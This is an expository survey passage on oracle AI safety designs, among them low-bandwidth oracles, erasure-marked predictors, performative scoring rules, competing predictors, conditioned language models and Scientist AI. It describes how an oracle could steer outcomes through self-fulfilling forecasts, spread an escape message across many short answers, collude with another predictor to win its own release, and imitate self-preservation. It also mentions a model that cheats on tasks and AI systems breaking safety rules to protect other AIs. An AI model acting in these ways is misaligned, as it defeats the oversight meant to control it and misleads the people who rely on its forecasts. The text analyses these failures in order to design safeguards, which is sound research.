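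In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect less goal-directed behaviour from some predictors. They call training "consequence-invariant" if it depends only on a fixed data set and prior assumptions, so that events after deployment don't update the predictor or affect which one developers keep. They argue that training that rewards outputs for their later effects selects for systems that steer the world.

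The counterfactual oracle does not fully meet this condition because it keeps learning after deployment. Its scored answers stay hidden, but its published answers help shape the firms and markets that people ask about next. Developers who compared several versions and kept the most accurate would depart further from the condition, much as population-based training does.

A system trained to predict may also acquire goals. Bengio and colleagues think that a language model trained to predict human writing may come to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, so an oracle built from a current language model would combine both kinds of training. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, already cheats on some tasks. If developers turned it into a forecaster by training it on hidden answers, the new training would correct that tendency only where it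 made a scored forecast worse.

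## Designs that seek safety without a directly specified objective

Training on hidden answers corrects a bad tendency only where that tendency makes the oracle less accurate, so some researchers have taken other approaches to safety. They try to limit what an oracle can do, regardless of what it has learned to pursue, or to train a predictor that doesn't choose its answers for their effects.

### A short list of allowed answers

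Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list L of answers that people consider safe. In the extreme case, the list contains just "yes" and "no". To allow more answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest message that might persuade someone to release the oracle, and permit only shorter ones. If the list really is safe, one answer from it cannot free the oracle, whatever the oracle's objective.

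The oracle still needs a reason to answer well. Suppose L is a list of companies, and the question is whose shares will perform best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank that the named company achieves. Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0. People read the answer at once and can act on it before the week ends, so the oracle may influence the result.

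Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether the oracle replies or stays silent. Suppose three companies' shares would rise by 10, 9 and 4 percent without an answer, and naming a company adds half a percentage point to its rise. The first company stays ahead whichever one the oracle names, so the question qualifies. But if naming a company adds two points, the oracle can lift the second from 9 to 11 percent and earn the full reward for naming it. Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent this. Answering "yes" when asked whether the manufacturer will fail could frighten its lenders as much as a long report would.

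The design allows questions for which nobody can write a scoring formula. For example, to choose a research project to support, people could fund both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Their judgment could be entirely subjective. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect a sufficiently intelligent oracle to work out what its judges are looking for.

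These designs require the reward to end with each episode. Suppose the designers consider any five-bit message safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. If they ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, the two could deliver a dangerous message in two harmless parts. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying and rewarding the first half before asking for the second.

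A single oracle whose objective covers later episodes could do the same over time. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text. The list makes one answer safe whatever the oracle's objective, but a long series of answers is safe only if the oracle is myopic.

### Erasure as a condition in the data

Christiano asked whether the counterfactual oracle needed a utility function at all. In 2019, Armstrong answered with a version that simply predicts the next observation in a sequence, yₙ, from the history h of earlier observations and predictions. When a random device erases a prediction, the system adds a marker, e, to the history. The oracle always predicts yₙ as if e had just been added, even when people are about to read its prediction.

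If no information leaks, then for every history h, every observation yₙ and any two predictions p and p′,

P(yₙ | h, e, p) = P(yₙ | h, e, p′).

This is the independence step from the original proof, restated as a property of the data. For company 20, the oracle would answer 6. The operators could also request a forecast without the marker, which would be the self-confirming 10.5. The difference of 4.5 would give them a warning of how far publication might move the outcome. Armstrong also extended the idea to systems that act, using a calculation much like a path-specific objective.

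Developers would still need a loss to train the predictor, and the predictor would have to learn what the marker means. If no marker appears near a bank run in the training data, a network might ignore the marker in a question about a bank and forecast the world in which people read its answer. A system with further aims could also fit the same history, as it could with other training data.

### Scoring forecasts that change the outcome

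Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always favours a self-consistent forecast, the kind that would tell operators what will happen after publication. For any such rule and any probability p* between 0 and 1, there is a world in which p* is the only self-consistent report but another report has a higher expected score. This remains true even among worlds where a change in the report produces a smaller change in the true probability.

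For example, let a report of p make the chance of some event

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2 · (p − 0.3).

If the oracle reports 30 percent, the true chance is also 30 percent and the expected squared penalty is 0.21. If it reports 23.3 percent, the true chance falls to 28.7 percent and the expected penalty to about 0.207. The oracle gets a slightly lower penalty by understating the risk, because the lower report makes the event less likely and so easier to predict.

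Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how large such errors can be. Let L be the greatest rate at which the true probability responds to the report, which is 0.2 here. For a yes-or-no question under the squared penalty, their result implies that the best report p satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L · |p − ½|.

If L is less than 1, the distance from p to the self-consistent report is at most L/(1 − L) times |p − ½|. In the example, the error of 0.053 and the distance of 0.067 both reach their limits.

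The scoring rules that Oesterheld and colleagues use to make these errors arbitrarily small for yes-or-no questions grow exponentially, so they penalize the same small mistake very differently at different probabilities. With L = 0.2 and a permitted error of 0.01, the penalty is about 11 times as large near a probability of two thirds as near one half. With a permitted error of 0.001, it is about 17 billion times as large. A network trained on such a rule might forecast well in one range and badly in the other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that limits errors this tightly has a similar imbalance.

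The discussion so far concerns an oracle that considers the effect of its report when choosing what to report. Repeated retraining on published results instead holds the outcome probabilities fixed during each round. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this retraining reaches a self-consistent forecast under suitable conditions, as does repeated gradient descent. "No-regret" learners are those whose average shortfall against the best alternative shrinks to zero, and their average prediction error also shrinks to zero. Prediction markets come close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader is small relative to the market.

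When a design relies on retraining, its safety depends on the training procedure rather than the formula. The network must not learn to search possible reports for the one with the best score, because that would bring back the original incentive.

Even an honest, self-consistent forecast can do harm, as announcing a 90 percent chance of a bank run would. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a rule designed to keep reports close to self-consistent still favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent report, which could be the harmful one.

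*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that self-confirming forecasts should mostly look good to their readers, because people who can see that acting on a forecast will end badly for them will act differently, and the forecast will fail. The post gives an exception in which an oracle predicts a falling market and each shareholder has reason to sell, even though the sales cause the fall. Depositors are in the same position, since anyone who expects the others to withdraw does best to withdraw first.

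### Predictors that compete

Separate forecasts for each action that people might take, as in Hudson's simulation, offer another way to avoid self-confirming predictions. A forecast affects the world through people's responses, so a forecast for one given response can no longer change the outcome. What remains is the incentive to steer people towards a predictable action, which competition between predictors is meant to remove. If people take action a and observe outcome y, predictor i receives

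Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, y) − the average of s(pⱼ, y) over the other predictors,

where pᵢ is its forecast for action a and s is a strictly proper scoring rule. The scores always add up to zero.

In the earlier example, a lone predictor gained by falsely giving action A only a 20 percent chance of success, which led the decision maker to choose B. Suppose instead that two predictors compete, and she judges each action by its more favourable forecast. If only one predictor gives the false forecast, the other's honest forecast still leads her to choose A. Under the logarithmic rule, the dishonest predictor's expected score is then −0.22 and the other's is +0.22. If both give A 20 percent, she chooses B and both score zero, but this outcome is unstable because either could raise its expected score by 0.22 by forecasting A honestly.

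Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium of this game, the decision maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities, and receives honest forecasts for it. Conversely, Hudson proves that any rule that achieves this without favoring any particular action, outcome or predictor must be zero-sum, so developers are very unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

The list of actions has to be detailed. Hudson imagines a professor who asks only which restaurant to visit. A predictor could still steer her towards a particular dish, because the forecasts do not specify what she will order. Adding every dish makes the list much longer, but she can repeatedly split it in half and ask for forecasts about each half, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 actions. Forecasts for actions she does not take may also be inaccurate, since nobody scores them. She can correct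 this by occasionally choosing at random among the actions she would be willing to take.

The theorem assumes that every predictor has the same information and maximizes its zero-sum score, so designers still depend on a written objective, though a different one. If both predictors also valued something outside the score, such as their own release, they could agree to report the false 20 percent and accept a score of zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that AI systems will have reason to collude whenever doing so serves their goals at people's expense, even if nobody programmed them to.

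### Conditioning a predictor after training

Operators can also influence the predictor's answers through its prompt, without changing its training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a system that predicts what a set of "cameras" will show. The cameras stand for the whole process that turned events in the world into training text. A prompt works as a condition on the prediction. Given the start of a document, the model infers what kind of world would have led the cameras to record that text, then predicts what they would record next.

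A business oracle's prompt could contain the manufacturer's past accounts, the opening lines of next year's report, and press coverage from a world where no forecast had appeared. This puts the condition "nobody reads the answer" in the prompt, so the developers do not need a reward for it.

But a prompt can supply only observations, which may not match the facts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. The picture stays the same if a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the lens. Similarly, an article stating that nobody published a forecast might be mistaken or fictional, and a good predictor would allow for that.

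Hubinger and colleagues tried a simple case with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When the title also named a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote in an introduction that a full solution would follow. The second prompt produced a more confident document, but they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt at a solution.

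Hubinger and colleagues' main worry, like the earlier one about forum posts, is that the model may reproduce what a hostile AI would write, for instance if people ask it for research from 2050. Asking for a great breakthrough today carries a similar risk, because the model may assign a higher probability to a hidden AI author than to a sudden human success. They therefore suggest asking for the work of people in a world without advanced AI. They also suggest labelling training documents with their dates and web addresses, so that operators can specify a source more reliably.

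All this assumes that the model is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues state that knowing only that a model was trained on a prediction task is not enough to use it safely for anything, since it might behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs. They say a language model might be, among other things, a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy, or a deceptive agent that seeks power. They want a myopic predictor with a fixed idea of what its cameras are. They consider producing one the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, because prediction is a simple objective, and they hope that tools for examining networks will catch the remaining failures. This is a judgment about what training tends to produce, and the counterfactual oracle's proof does not support it.

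Later work raises doubts about starting from human text. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives could explain why some AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so does not advance the user's goal. A commenter on *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers commonly apply after the prediction stage, can make a model less myopic. Hubinger and colleagues think a model may remain a predictor after such training but are unsure.

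### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to agents that learn from rewards and might one day seize control of those rewards. In the 2026 paper from the research organization LawZero and several universities, Bengio and colleagues contrast the design with earlier oracle research, which tried to contain a superintelligence after it was built. They want instead to train the system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences.

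The central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability Q(y | x) that statement y is true given statement x. Its target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is a broad prior and Dₙ is a fixed set of n records. The training loss is zero only if Q matches this target on every query.

Before training, a separate process rewrites the source texts. If a newspaper claims that the manufacturer is solvent, the process records that the newspaper made this claim on a certain date. Whether the manufacturer is solvent becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability to explain this claim and others. Users can then ask whether the manufacturer is solvent, rather than what a journalist would write. Similarly, a text that expresses a desire for power becomes evidence about its writer rather than an example for the Predictor to imitate.

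The Predictor may forecast the effects of its own published answers, but it treats each answer as something an outsider has set, and those effects send no training signal back to it. A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a report q such that

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where "do" marks an outside intervention. Where there are several solutions, as in the bank-run example, the designers write an explicit rule for choosing among them, such as preferring the one least likely to cause harm. If no solution exists, the scaffold can publish the report that comes closest. A guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the estimated risk of harm too far above the risk of staying silent.

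The scaffold thus reintroduces direct specification. Its criteria are ordinary code that people can inspect and change without retraining anything, like the evaluation function of a chess program, but they depend on a learned model's understanding of "harm". Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimization might by itself solve the alignment problem, but they need the definition only for the guardrail and for their analysis.

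To make the Predictor's lack of a stake precise, they imagine swapping future outcomes that are interchangeable under the prior. Training must work the same way after the swap, so it cannot favour a predictor for bringing about one of these outcomes rather than another. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and published forecasts influence the direction. A predictor with the same left-right symmetry cannot draw the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to draw it equally towards −5. It can still draw the number towards zero, which the swap does not move. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the prior has.

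Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their loss. C_bad is the factor by which training can increase that share. For example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

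Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality, assuming a limit on how much training concentrates on dangerous predictors. They also prove that the ideal target Pₙ has the required symmetry. They argue, but do not prove, that both quantities are small. They reason that serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries, that few predictors would do this by chance, and that no training signal selects for it. The bound does not cover a single mistaken forecast that ruins a manufacturer, deliberate misuse, or several Predictors that influence one another.

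Much of the engineering is also still missing. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the process that rewrites texts but gives no complete algorithm, and it does not test whether current training methods can meet its other requirements. It would be hard to certify from behaviour alone that training treats the swapped outcomes alike. The design assumes that a sentence such as "the firm is solvent" keeps its intended meaning when it names a hidden variable, and a network might encode beliefs that it cannot express in words. Bengio and colleagues propose fine-tuning an existing language model with the new objective as a partial test, although a full Scientist AI would not start from such a model. *AI Safety* recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

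### How much each design still depends on a known objective

The table compares the designs by what their users would still have to know about the system's aim.

| Design | Main source of safety | New premise | Remaining dependence on a known objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth oracle | A short list of answers | No listed answer is dangerous, and the question is top answer preserving | None for escape through one answer; myopia for a series |
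| Counterfactual sequence predictor | An erasure marker in the data | The predictor has learned what the marker means | It must aim only at predicting the next observation |
| Training with outcomes held fixed | A procedure that does not reward influence | The self-consistent forecast it reaches is harmless | The network must not search for the report with the best score |
| Joint scoring | Competition between predictors | They share the same information, and the list of actions is detailed enough | Each must maximize its zero-sum score and value nothing outside it |
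| Conditioned predictor | A prompt that describes a safe situation | The model accepts the description and does not predict a hostile AI | It must be a myopic predictor with a fixed idea of its cameras |
| Scientist AI | Training without a signal from consequences, plus a guardrail | Dangerous predictors are rare, and training does not favour them | The Predictor must come close to the honest target; the scaffold's criteria are written directly |
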